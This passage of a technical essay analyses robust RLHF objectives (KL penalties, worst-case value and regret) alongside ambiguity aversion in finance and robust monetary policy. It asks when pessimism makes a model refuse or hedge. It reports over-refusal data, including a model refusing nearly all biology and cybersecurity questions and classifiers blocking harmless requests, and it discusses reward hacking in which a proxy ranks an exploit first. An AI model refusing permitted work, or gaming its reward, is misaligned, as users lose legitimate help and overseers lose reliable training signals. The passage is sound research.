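The left side sums to one over all replies. So does the right side apart from the factor κ/β, because the adversary uses its whole allowance. The factor must therefore be one, and

$$\Delta(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This loss, averaged over the policy's replies, equals β times the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. Subtracting the KL penalty from the expected reward gives the lowest expected reward that this adversary can cause.

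Suppose two replies have rewards of 2 and 1, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. The adversary lowers the first reward by ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both become 1.62. The rewards become equal in general because the best policy is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), so the adversary's change, β ln(π/π_ref), equals the reward minus a constant. Subtracting that change from the reward leaves the same constant for every reply. Brekelmans and colleagues relate this to the property of games that a player who mixes several moves must be indifferent between them.

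They also use it to guarantee that the policy earns at least 1.62 on average if the true rewards are anywhere in the adversary's set. Husain and colleagues add that the policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This means little for a single reply to a single prompt, because every policy is optimal when all replies get the same reward.

The penalty guards against relying on high scores for replies that the reference policy rarely gives, because the adversary can lower those scores the most. The adversary can take at most 0.69β off the score of a reply that the reference policy gives half the time, but up to 13.8β off one that the reference policy gives one time in a million. A policy hedges against these reductions by staying near the reference policy.

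Whether that is cautious depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy recommends the full database upgrade in 10 percent of its replies and the partial one in the rest, and the reward model scores the full upgrade a point higher. Doubling β from 1 to 2 gives the adversary more freedom and lowers the best policy's share of full upgrades from 23 to 15 percent. If the reference policy instead recommends the full upgrade in 90 percent of its replies and the reward model scores the partial one a point higher, the same doubling raises the share of full upgrades from 77 to 85 percent. In this second case, guarding against the worst case makes the model less cautious.

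A developer can use both adversaries at once by training on adjusted rewards with a KL penalty. The KL penalty's adversary gets stronger as β rises, while the adjusted reward's adversary gets weaker as θ rises. If θ is tied to β, raising β to keep the policy closer to the reference policy also makes it less cautious about disputed scores.

The errors in the KL adversary's set may not resemble those of a real reward model. If a reward model overrates flattery and the reference policy already flatters often, the KL penalty offers little protection. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. This is compatible with the duality, which shows that some set of errors justifies the penalty but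 not that those errors are plausible.

### Value and regret

Wang and colleagues change both the adversary and the quantity it attacks. They constrain the adversary with a Wasserstein ball instead of a KL ball, so the limit is on how far it can move the scores. In their setting, it has a budget δ for each prompt, which it can divide among the replies by raising or lowering their scores. Unlike an adversary constrained by a KL ball, it can assign scores that no reward model gave.

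This adversary also picks one set of scores for the whole policy, while the adjusted reward lets the adversary pick a new distribution for each reply. With one set of scores, a policy can benefit from mixing replies. If one reward model scores two replies 4 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 4, each reply's lowest score is 0. A policy that gives each reply half the time averages 2 whichever model is right, much as tossing a coin to choose between red and black protects a player who faces Urn I.

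Worst-case value is the lowest average score that the adversary can leave the policy with. Worst-case regret is the largest gap the adversary can open between the policy and the best policy for the same altered scores. A policy has low regret if no plausible correction to the scores would show that a different policy was much better. For proxy scores r̂ the two objectives are

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\Big\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\Big\{\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i\Big\}$$

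In the first case, the adversary subtracts its whole budget from the score of the reply that the policy gives most often. In the second, it adds its whole budget to the score of a high-scoring reply that the policy gives too rarely.

Suppose three replies score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Probability of each reply | Average score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
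| 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The even split has the best worst-case value, and the 75 to 25 split has the lowest worst-case regret. With that second split, the policy falls short of the best reply by 0.75 whether the adversary raises the first score to 5 or the second to 4.

Wang and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. The value objective always has a solution that divides the probability evenly among some number of top-scoring replies. Under the regret objective, each reply other than the best gets a probability of (r̂ − t)/δ if its score r̂ is above a threshold t, and the best reply gets the rest. The threshold here is 1.5, so the second reply gets 0.5/2 = 25 percent. Both solutions become more even as the budget grows, but the regret solution does so more slowly. With δ = 6, the value solution gives all three replies equal probability,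 while the regret solution still makes the first reply ten times as likely as the third.

Wang and colleagues call worst-case value over-pessimistic, referring to this even spreading of probability across replies. The term is unrelated to refusing, and the replies at the top of the list may all be direct answers.

They also prove that if the true rewards rank the replies in the same order as the proxy, the regret solution earns at least as much true reward as the value solution. This condition excludes the most worrying cases, since reward hacking often means that the proxy ranks the wrong reply first. If the first reply in the example is an exploit with a true reward of 0 and the second has a true reward of 2, the even split earns 1 and the regret solution earns 0.5. Which objective does better in training therefore depends on how often the proxy's ranking is wrong, and finding that out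 takes an experiment.

### A test on a small model

The regret objective needs only a small change to GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several replies to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the scores, which is largest for replies that score well but that the policy seldom gives. The policy is thus encouraged to try promising replies, which looks more like exploration than caution. In their main version, the bonus is spread over the whole group, and its budget grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In a simpler "hard" version, a single reply gets the entire bonus.

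The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, trained on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. The proxy was a reward model that agreed with the judge, a larger reward model, on 85.7 percent of held-out pairs. Each method ran with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest judge score, as an improvement over the initial policy.

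| Method | Peak score with the judge | KL divergence from the initial policy at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, main version | 1.43 | 32 |

Training against the worst-case value did worse than training with no protection, and the main regret method did best. The policies trained on value and on regret had moved about equally far from the initial policy when they peaked, so staying closer to the start does not explain the value method's low score. The low score fits the theory, in which the worst-case value objective moves probability from better replies to worse ones even when the proxy has ranked them correctly.

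The gap between 0.79 and 1.43 probably overstates the benefit of regret itself. Wang and colleagues tuned the budget and other settings for the regret method but used a fixed budget for the value method. The hard version, which lacks some of the refinements, scored 1.17, well above the value method but slightly below PPO and GRPO. Some of the main version's lead must therefore come from how it distributes the bonus and adjusts the budget. Peak scores also don't show how far quality falls if training continues.

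The quality of the proxy also matters. Over-optimization was more severe and the methods' results differed more when the proxy agreed with the judge on only 73.6 percent of pairs. When it agreed on 95.2 percent, the results were close. The choice of worst case makes the most difference when the reward model is informative but often wrong.

These results seem to contradict those of Coste and colleagues, whose pessimistic ensembles matched or beat a single reward model. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Wang and colleagues built their ensemble from five small models of different designs, each of which may have been less accurate than the single proxy. They also left out the KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues needed to stop over-optimization with PPO. Penalising variance did help within the ensemble, raising the peak from 0.94 to 1.00.

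The two kinds of pessimism also penalise different things. An ensemble penalises replies that its members score differently, which are often the ones that exploit an error. The value objective penalises whichever reply the policy gives most often, however good the evidence for it. So the first kind can reduce reward hacking even though the second wastes much of the information in the proxy.

Neither experiment counted refusals or hedged answers. If the even spreading did show up in replies to users, it would probably look like inconsistency. A model trained on worst-case value and asked many times about the database upgrade might recommend the full upgrade in half of its replies and the partial one in the other half, while giving the correct failure rate in both. Users would not notice the spreading if the top-scoring replies all gave the same advice in different words.

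## When does a worst-case objective favour refusing or hedging?

A worst-case objective can lower the value of a reply only if its reward is uncertain. If every grader would give a refusal the same score, the objective leaves the refusal's value unchanged and lowers the value of direct answers whose scores are uncertain, so refusing becomes more attractive. If graders disagree about refusals, or all score them very low, refusals may gain nothing.

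### A reply with a fixed score

Take the earlier reply that eight of ten reward models score at 2 and two score at −1, and suppose it is a direct answer to a question about a medicine. Its average score is 1.4. All ten models give a refusal 0.5, so ordinary training favours the answer. The adjusted reward of Hahami and colleagues lowers the answer to 0.43 when θ is 1 and leaves the refusal at 0.5. The two are equal when

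$$-\theta\ln\left(0.8\,e^{-2/\theta}+0.2\,e^{1/\theta}\right)=0.5$$

The solution is θ = 1.08, and the refusal is worth more at any smaller θ. With a KL ball, the adversary must raise the combined weight on the two low scores from 20 to 50 percent to lower the answer's value to 0.5. That requires a radius of 0.223 nats, so the refusal is worth more at any larger radius.

The trained policy changes gradually around the switching point. If the reference policy gives the two replies equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy chooses the refusal over the other reply 29 percent of the time without an adversary, 52 percent when θ is 1 and 67 percent when θ is 0.5.

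If five of the reward models instead score the refusal at 2 and the other five at −1, the refusal's average is still 0.5, but its adjusted reward at θ = 1 is −0.36, and the answer has a higher adjusted reward at every θ. The answer's is also higher at every θ if all ten models score the refusal at −2, because the adversary can't lower the answer's reward below −1.

The way a developer puts the reward models on a common scale can determine which reply has the fixed score. Suppose one model scores the answer 2 points above the refusal and another scores it 1 point below. If the developer subtracts each model's score for the refusal, the refusal has a fixed score of 0 and the answer's lowest score is −1, so a worst-case rule favours the refusal. If the developer instead subtracts each model's score for the answer, the answer has a fixed score of 0 and the refusal's lowest score is −2, so the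 same rule favours the answer.

Other worst-case methods do not give refusals this advantage. The adversary in Wang and colleagues' method can change the score of any reply, including a refusal, and refusing can itself produce high regret under their objective. KLDPO's adversary reweights comparisons, in which a refusal has no fixed loss.

### How the discount shrinks with the stakes

The discount on a small bet differs greatly between a KL ball and a multiplier. With a multiplier, it is about σ²/(2θ), where σ² is the variance of the payoff. This is the same formula as for reward scores that follow a bell curve.

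With a ball, the adversary multiplies the reference model by e^(−ku) and picks the k that uses its whole allowance. If the distortion is mild, this lowers the average by about kσ² and uses about k²σ²/2 nats, so k is √(2η)/σ. The amounts subtracted from the average are therefore

$$\text{ball: }\sqrt{2\eta\,\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad\text{multiplier: }\frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta}$$

If all payoffs shrink to a tenth, the standard deviation σ also shrinks to a tenth and the variance to a hundredth. The ball's discount therefore falls to a tenth and the multiplier's to a hundredth. The ball's formula is approximate, but its discount scales exactly with the payoffs at any radius, because rescaling them doesn't change which distribution in the ball is worst.

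The table shows scaled-down versions of the bet that pays 10 or 0, with θ = 5 and the matching radius of 0.328 nats. Percentages are shares of the prize, and the bet is worth 50 percent without an adversary.

| Prize for heads | Value with the ball | Value with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 (11.9%) | 2.83 (28.3%) |
| 1 | 0.119 (11.9%) | 0.475 (47.5%) |
| 0.1 | 0.0119 (11.9%) | 0.0498 (49.8%) |

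The ball produces first-order aversion to ambiguity and the multiplier produces second-order aversion, in the terms Segal and Spivak (1990) used for risk in *First order versus second order risk aversion*. As a bet gets smaller, the discount shrinks in proportion to the bet's size under first-order aversion and with the square of its size under second-order aversion. Someone with a smooth utility function has second-order aversion and accepts any favourable bet if the stakes are small enough. Someone with first-order aversion can turn down a favourable bet however small the stakes.

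### Investors who neither buy nor sell

First-order aversion can make people stay out of a market. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) studied an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and one with unknown odds. The investor can also sell the uncertain asset short, betting that it will do badly. They showed that the investor neither buys nor sells short over a range of prices, whereas under ordinary expected utility there is exactly one such price.

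Suppose a ticket pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and a player considers any chance of heads within a ball of 0.082 nats around even odds, which runs from 30 to 70 percent. The player buys if the price is below 3, sells short if it is above 7, and does nothing in between. A player who has a multiplier of θ = 5 instead of a ball does nothing only at a price of exactly 5. At 4.90 they buy about a fiftieth of a ticket, and at 4 about a fifth.

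Dow and Werlang used probabilities that need not add up to one. Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, derive the same behaviour from a set of distributions. When an asset's average return above the interest rate lies somewhere in an interval, the investor buys if the whole interval is above zero, sells short if all of it is below zero, and otherwise stays out. While the investor is out, small changes in the best estimate don't change the holding, which economists call portfolio inertia. More ambiguity can drive the investor out of the market, while more variance only makes the holding smaller. Multiplier preferences can't produce either result, because they rank such assets the same way as expected utility with a more concave utility function.

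The investor's fallback can itself be risky. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, the alternative to stocks is a bond whose real return varies with inflation. The investor knows the odds for the bond but not for stocks, and may hold only the bond. The equivalent for a language model would be any reply whose reception the developer can predict, including a blunt answer that a known share of people dislike.

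### Which prompts a model would decline

Suppose a refusal has a fixed score and a direct answer scores m higher on average, with a standard deviation of σ. If each reply has its own ball of radius η, the refusal has the higher worst-case score whenever m is less than about σ√(2η). At a radius of 0.02 nats, this threshold is about a fifth of a standard deviation. In theory, the model therefore declines a range of prompts, including both trivial and serious questions.

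Suppose the answer leads the refusal by 0.15 and the standard deviation is 1. The ball subtracts 0.2 and a multiplier with θ = 2 subtracts 0.25, so the refusal scores higher under both. On a prompt with a tenth of the stakes, the lead is 0.015. The refusal still scores higher under the ball, which subtracts 0.02, but the answer scores higher under the multiplier, which subtracts only 0.0025.

Two features of actual training weaken this prediction. First, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy when differences in reward are small. On the low-stakes prompt, with β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the ball raises the share of refusals only from 46 to 51 percent. Second, a developer may use one ball for all prompts together. The adversary then makes most of its allowed changes where the stakes are highest, and a single low-stakes prompt gets about the same treatment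 as it would under a multiplier.

A multiplier never rules out a favourable bet if the player can take a small part of it. The closest equivalent in a conversation is a partial answer. In the medicine example, the full answer scores 1.5 above the refusal with eight models and 1.5 below it with two. Suppose a partial answer can earn any fraction t of that gain or loss. With a ball, a partial answer is never the best choice, because the full answer is better if the radius is below 0.223 nats and the refusal is better if it is above. With a multiplier, the best fraction is 0.46θ, up to a maximum of 1. At θ = 1 the model would give 46 percent of an answer, which is worth 0.72, compared with 0.50 for refusing and 0.43 for answering in full.

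In this example, a ball leads to refusals and a multiplier leads to hedging. At θ = 1 the multiplier prefers a refusal to a full answer, but only because those are the only two options. The hedging depends on graders who give partial credit for partial answers, and the evidence suggests that many reward models do not give it.

### How reward models score refusals and hedges

None of the models in the evidence below is known to have been trained on a worst-case objective. The evidence can show whether refusals and hedges meet the condition of scoring steadily and reasonably high, but not how such an objective would affect a model.

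Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, wrote five kinds of reply to the same requests: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of safer information, a deliberately vague partial answer, and full compliance. They scored the replies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. On requests that looked harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the user's stated motive, while others ranked it lower. On harmless-looking requests, most of the models favoured full or partial answers, but favoured refusals when a malicious motive was added.

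An adversary with access to all six sets of scores could therefore exploit disagreement between them on requests that look harmful, some of which are harmless in context. Where the models all score a refusal highest, ordinary training already favours refusing.

The reward models often scored the vague partial answers lowest of all the alternatives to full compliance. The 480 people in the same study liked these answers best of those alternatives, and had less than half as many negative reactions to them as to flat refusals. Reward models like these would not give high scores to the partial answers that a multiplier favours in the medicine example.

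Expressions of uncertainty also score badly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and leaving others plain. A good reward model should prefer a plain right answer to a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. All five tended to prefer the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one, though one model did the opposite on one of the four sets of questions. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, the models picked the right one 22.6 percentage points less often on average.

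All five reward models penalised hedging, by between 9 and 31 points. Because they share this bias, a worst-case rule over them would not correct it, and would probably lower the scores of hedged replies further.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separates hedged from plain answers, and removing it before the model calculated its score. The penalty for hedging then fell below 2 points for every model. The edited models preferred plain answers more often when they had ranked the answers correctly than when they had not, so hedging now lowered the score less on questions that the model got wrong.

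Stock refusals could come closest to having a fixed score, because graders have less to disagree about in a sentence that never changes than in a tailored explanation. They can still disagree about whether the prompt called for a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted 144 refusals without reasons from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 72 percent of them were identical. Newer models gave reasons that varied with the request.

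Developers can also reward refusals without using an adversary. One of the rule-based rewards in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous request about an image and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the image showed. A model that maximises the average score would refuse every such request. A second version cut the score for refusing to −0.2, which removed the incentive. A high refusal rate is therefore a sign of worst-case training only if the average score favours answering.

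### Grading that rewards a guess

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluating models this way teaches them to guess when unsure, as students do in exams. They want developers of existing benchmarks to change the scoring, because adding tests for false statements would leave the incentive in place.

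A worst-case objective doesn't favour admitting ignorance when a correct guess scores 1 and both a wrong guess and an admission score 0. The admission's score is fixed, but it is no higher than the lowest score a guess can get, so no distribution makes guessing worse than admitting ignorance.

Admitting ignorance can win only if wrong answers cost something. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises the average reward should then answer only if its chance of being right is above

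$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which is 50 percent when the penalty for a mistake is λ = 1 and 99 percent when λ = 100. A worst-case objective raises this threshold. With λ = 1 and a ball of 0.087 nats, a model that is 70 percent sure has a worst-case probability of being right of 50 percent, so it should answer only when it is more than 70 percent sure. A developer could get the same threshold without an adversary by raising λ to 2.33, so in this setting robustness to errors in the model's confidence leads to the same behaviour as a larger penalty for mistakes.

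The incentive to answer may be visible in deployed models. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta) tested four models from different companies on 400 prompts that were ambiguous, contradictory, nonsensical or missing necessary information. The models gave substantive answers to between 58.0 and 98.8 percent of the prompts, when they should have asked for clarification or refused. An instruction to ask for clarification reduced the rate for only one of the four. The study doesn't trace the behaviour to the grading, but it shows that refusing too rarely can be a bigger problem than refusing too often.

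### How often recent models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous, like the question about killing a Linux process. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran ten public prompt sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". The models answered nearly every prompt in them, so these sets are no longer much use for comparing training methods.

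A test for evasiveness after robust training needs to measure both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, because a model can score perfectly on either measure alone by refusing or answering everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two shares for this reason, and gives more weight to the refusals. Its harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm.

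The remaining refusals of harmless requests are concentrated in a few subjects. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the company Vals AI, Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. On about 8 percent of the tasks in another index, an older model answered in place of Fable 5.

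Those blocks came largely from classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it. It now blocks far fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. This caution comes from the filter's design, and it would look the same to a user whatever objective the model had been trained on.

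Training can still change how often a model refuses. Anthropic found that in cybersecurity coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often.

Taking the worst case over several graders can discourage refusing if one of them penalises refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reduces over-refusal by rewarding responses to harmless prompts with the average of two scores, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from a language model that penalises refusals. If a developer used the lower score instead of the average, a refusal that the reward model scored leniently would get a lower reward, because only the language model's score would count.

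Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the intent was unclear. Their example is someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be for a school project or for building explosives. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give the most helpful reply that stays within safety limits, which may be a general answer without the dangerous details. OpenAI says that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals.

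Safe completions give a model the partial answers that the medicine example lacked at first, and graders who reward them. They should also lower the score of an outright refusal wherever a safe and useful answer exists. If the refusal in that example scored 0 instead of 0.5, the radius above which it beats the full answer would rise from 0.22 to 0.51 nats, and the θ below which it does so would fall from 1.08 to 0.64.

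## Does preparing for the worst case always mean acting cautiously?

An adversary can't lower the score of a refusal if that score is fixed, but many decisions have no such option. A central bank that leaves interest rates alone while inflation rises may be making a serious mistake, so fear of the worst can lead it to act more forcefully, much as fear of model error led the doubtful consumer to save more. Economists studying this problem have found cases where the bank should act more forcefully and cases where it should act more cautiously.

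### Brainard's argument for doing less

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly a policymaker should use an instrument of uncertain strength. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, restates the argument for a central bank with an inflation target. The bank sees a disturbance x that will push inflation off target, and it changes the interest rate by r. Inflation then misses the target by

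$$y = x-(k+\varepsilon)\,r+u$$

Here k is the expected effect of one unit of r, ε is the error in that estimate, with variance σ², and u covers everything else the bank cannot foresee. If the loss is the square of the miss, the average loss is lowest at

$$r=\frac{x}{k+\sigma^2/k}$$

A bank that knew k, the strength of its instrument, would set r = x/k and cancel the whole disturbance. A bank that is unsure of k chooses a smaller r, because r multiplies the error in k, so a larger r makes inflation more variable. Uncertainty about u doesn't change the decision, because u adds the same variability whatever the bank does.

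Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, describes the rule of thumb that many economists took from Brainard's work, which is to work out the best policy change as if there were no uncertainty and then make a smaller one. Barlevy points out that Brainard claimed this only for certain kinds of uncertainty.

### An adversary that weakens the instrument

Suppose inflation is 1 point too high. Raising the interest rate by 1 point lowers inflation by b points, where b is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability under the reference model. If the bank raises the rate by a points, its loss is (1 − ba)². The average loss is 1 − 2a + 1.25a², which is lowest when a is 0.8. Brainard's formula gives the same answer, with k = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A bank that knew b was 1 would raise the rate by a full point, so the uncertainty cuts its response by a fifth.

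At 0.8, a weak instrument leaves inflation 0.6 points too high, for a loss of 0.36. A strong one overshoots by only 0.2 points, for a loss of 0.04. The adversary therefore makes the weak instrument more likely. If it raises that probability to p, the bank's best response is

$$a=\frac{1.5-p}{2.25-2p}$$

The table shows the result for several KL balls.

| Radius (nats) | Worst-case chance of a weak instrument | Robust action | Worst-case loss | Average loss under the reference model |
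|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.020 | 60% | 0.86 | 0.229 | 0.204 |
| 0.082 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.247 | 0.225 |
| 0.131 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Robustness removes the restraint that came from averaging, because once the adversary has made the instrument weak, the main risk is doing too little. If the bank moves a full point, it misses by half a point whether the instrument is weak or strong, so the adversary can't raise the loss and a larger ball doesn't change the action. With a multiplier θ, the action also rises as θ falls, but it reaches 1 only in the limit.

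The bank accepts a higher average loss in exchange for one that does not vary. This is cautious in the sense that the bank prefers less variable outcomes, but it gets them through a larger intervention. "Cautious" can mean either steadier results or smaller interventions, and the two can conflict.

### An instrument that may backfire

Now let b be −0.5 or 2.5, again with equal probability. The expected effect is still 1, but a rate rise might increase inflation. Averaging recommends a rise of 0.31 points. With a ball of 0.02 nats the bank raises the rate by 0.26 points, and from about 0.243 nats on it leaves the rate unchanged. In both examples the adversary favours the lower value of b. The bank should respond with a larger rise if that value means a rate rise has only a weak effect, but with a smaller rise or none if it means a rate rise increases inflation.

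Barlevy finds a similar split for a bank that knows the range of possible effects but not their probabilities. If the whole range is positive, the bank divides the disturbance by the midpoint of the range. A range from 0.5 to 1.5 has a midpoint of 1, so the bank responds fully, as if there were no uncertainty. If the best guess is still 1 but the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the bank raises the rate by only 0.67 points. With a range from 0.2 to 1.2, the bank worries that the rate change will have too little effect and raises the rate by 1.43 points, more than it would if it were sure the effect was 1.

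If the range includes any negative values, the bank does nothing. It therefore responds fully when the range is 0.01 to 1.99 but not at all when it is −0.01 to 2.01. In the second case, doing nothing instead of responding fully lowers the worst-case loss from 1.02 to 1, but raises the loss from 0 to 1 if the true effect is 1. Barlevy sees "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in this.

Barlevy also concludes that robust policy shows a more extreme form of Brainard's restraint. This is right when the sign of the effect is in doubt, but Barlevy's formula gives no restraint when the sign is known and the range is symmetric.

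### What the central-bank studies found

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, lists five early applications of robust control to monetary policy, published between 1999 and 2002. In all five, a central bank using robust control tended to respond more strongly to news than one with no doubts about its model. This is a stronger effect than in the first example, where robustness only restored the full response.

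In Giannoni's study, a central bank follows a Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate from current inflation and the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output). The bank dislikes swings in the interest rate as well as in inflation and output, so it normally offsets only part of each shock. It knows only a 95 percent confidence interval for how strongly spending reacts to interest rates, and another for how strongly prices react to output. In the worst case within those intervals, shocks have unusually large effects on inflation and output.

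With the response to the output gap held fixed, the best response to a point of inflation rises from 2.2 to 8.3 points on the interest rate. The stronger rule raises the bank's loss from 2.28 to 2.46 if its estimates are right, but lowers it from 3.30 to 3.02 in the worst case. Under the original estimates, the standard deviation of the interest rate rises only from about 2.6 to 3.1 percentage points, because inflation and output now vary less. Giannoni considers this policymaker even more cautious than Brainard's, and writes that "caution induces the policymaker to be more responsive". A follow-up, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, finds that a stronger response is also likely when the bank is unsure how the shocks behave.

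In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock (2002) found that how strongly the best policy responded in one model of the American economy depended on what the adversary could change. Without an adversary, the best Taylor rule raised the interest rate by 2.7 points for each point of inflation and by 1.6 for each point of the output gap. When the adversary could distort both the model and the shocks, these responses rose to 6.4 and 2.8. When it could distort only the model's coefficients, in ways that might change over time, they were 3.2 and 2.3.

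Finally, Onatski and Stock considered linear distortions that were constant over time. The rules that withstood the largest distortions responded about as strongly to the output gap as the original rule did, but less strongly to inflation. Their explanation for the forceful rules resembles the weak-instrument example, because the worst case is an economy that is unstable without intervention and barely responds to policy.

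Doubt about how long shocks last can also make a worst-case central bank respond more strongly. Thomas Sargent made this argument in 1999 when discussing the model in Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies* (1999). In Barlevy's simplified version, a share ρ of each disturbance survives into the next period, and the bank must act before it sees the new value. Suppose ρ is either 0.5 or 0.9. If the bank offsets 0.7 of the last disturbance, it is off by 0.2 either way. But disturbances build up more when ρ is 0.9, so the extra loss is about four times as large. A worst-case bank therefore offsets 0.77, which makes the two extra losses equal.

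A bank that thinks the two values equally likely and minimises its average loss would offset 0.82, more than the worst-case bank would. The stronger response therefore does not require aversion to ambiguity. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) similarly finds that, for a bank that averages over known probabilities, uncertainty about the persistence of inflation can make a more aggressive policy optimal, while uncertainty about other parameters makes policy less aggressive. This exception to Brainard's principle goes back to work by Roger Craine in 1979, according to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023).

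A response can also look strong or weak depending on which target an observer watches. In another of Barlevy's examples, a shock raises inflation by 1 point, and the bank can lower inflation only by reducing output. Suppose it cares equally about both, and its best guess is that giving up a point of output lowers inflation by a point. It then leaves inflation half a point too high and output half a point too low. If giving up a point of output might lower inflation by only half a point, a bank that plans for the worst case lets inflation rise by 0.8 points. If the best guess was right, output then falls by only 0.2 points. The worst-case bank therefore protects output more aggressively than a bank that trusts its best guess, but it does less to fight inflation.

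### What decides the direction

The direction depends on which error causes the largest loss in the worst case. With two possible cases, as in the examples with b, the robust action moves towards whatever would suit the case where the action with the lowest average loss does worse. For a small KL ball, the discount derived earlier generalizes this rule. The adversary adds about √(2η) times the standard deviation of the loss to the average loss, so the robust action moves in whichever direction makes the loss less variable, which can mean doing more or doing less.

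A hypothetical assistant checks prescriptions and can either warn the user about a dangerous combination of drugs or stay silent. The chance of danger is 5 percent, and graders deduct 10 points for a missed warning and 1 point for a false alarm. Silence loses 0.5 points on average and a warning loses 0.95, so an assistant trained on the average would stay silent. With a ball of about 0.07 nats, the adversary can raise the chance of danger to 15 percent, and silence then loses 1.5 points on average. A warning never loses more than 1 point, so the worst-case objective favours warning.

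If graders punished a lost file ten times as heavily as a needless interruption, the same arithmetic would lead an assistant to warn and intervene more often when a command might delete important files. With the penalties reversed, the worst-case objective would favour silence in borderline cases. Both predictions are inferences from the model, not measurements of any trained assistant.

### Does the result depend on squared losses?

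Models of monetary policy usually measure loss as the squared distance from a target, but few graders of language models score replies that way. The forceful responses might therefore come from squaring the distance. We can test this with the weak-instrument example, because its loss is easy to change.

| Loss | Action with the lowest average loss | Robust action with a ball above 0.131 nats |
|---|---|---|
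| Size of the miss | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Square of the miss | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Fourth power of the miss | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The robust action is stronger in every row. The loss function changes how much restraint averaging recommends and how smoothly that restraint disappears as the radius grows. When the loss is the absolute size of the miss, the action stays at 0.67 until the radius reaches 0.131 nats and then jumps to 1. Even when the loss from overshooting is four times the loss from undershooting by the same distance, a large enough ball raises the action from 0.70 to 0.86. This is because the action that minimizes average loss is already low enough that a weak instrument is still the worse case.

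Onatski and Stock also tried a loss that counts only the largest deviation ever reached. Their robust rule then responded to inflation with 4.8 points and to the output gap with 3.3, still well above the original 2.7 and 1.6.

Doing nothing is also rarely safe in these models, and the objection applies more strongly to this feature. In the first example, inaction leaves inflation a full point too high however strong the instrument is. In the database example, by contrast, the partial upgrade was a safe option. Barlevy reports few general results and recommends solving each application separately.

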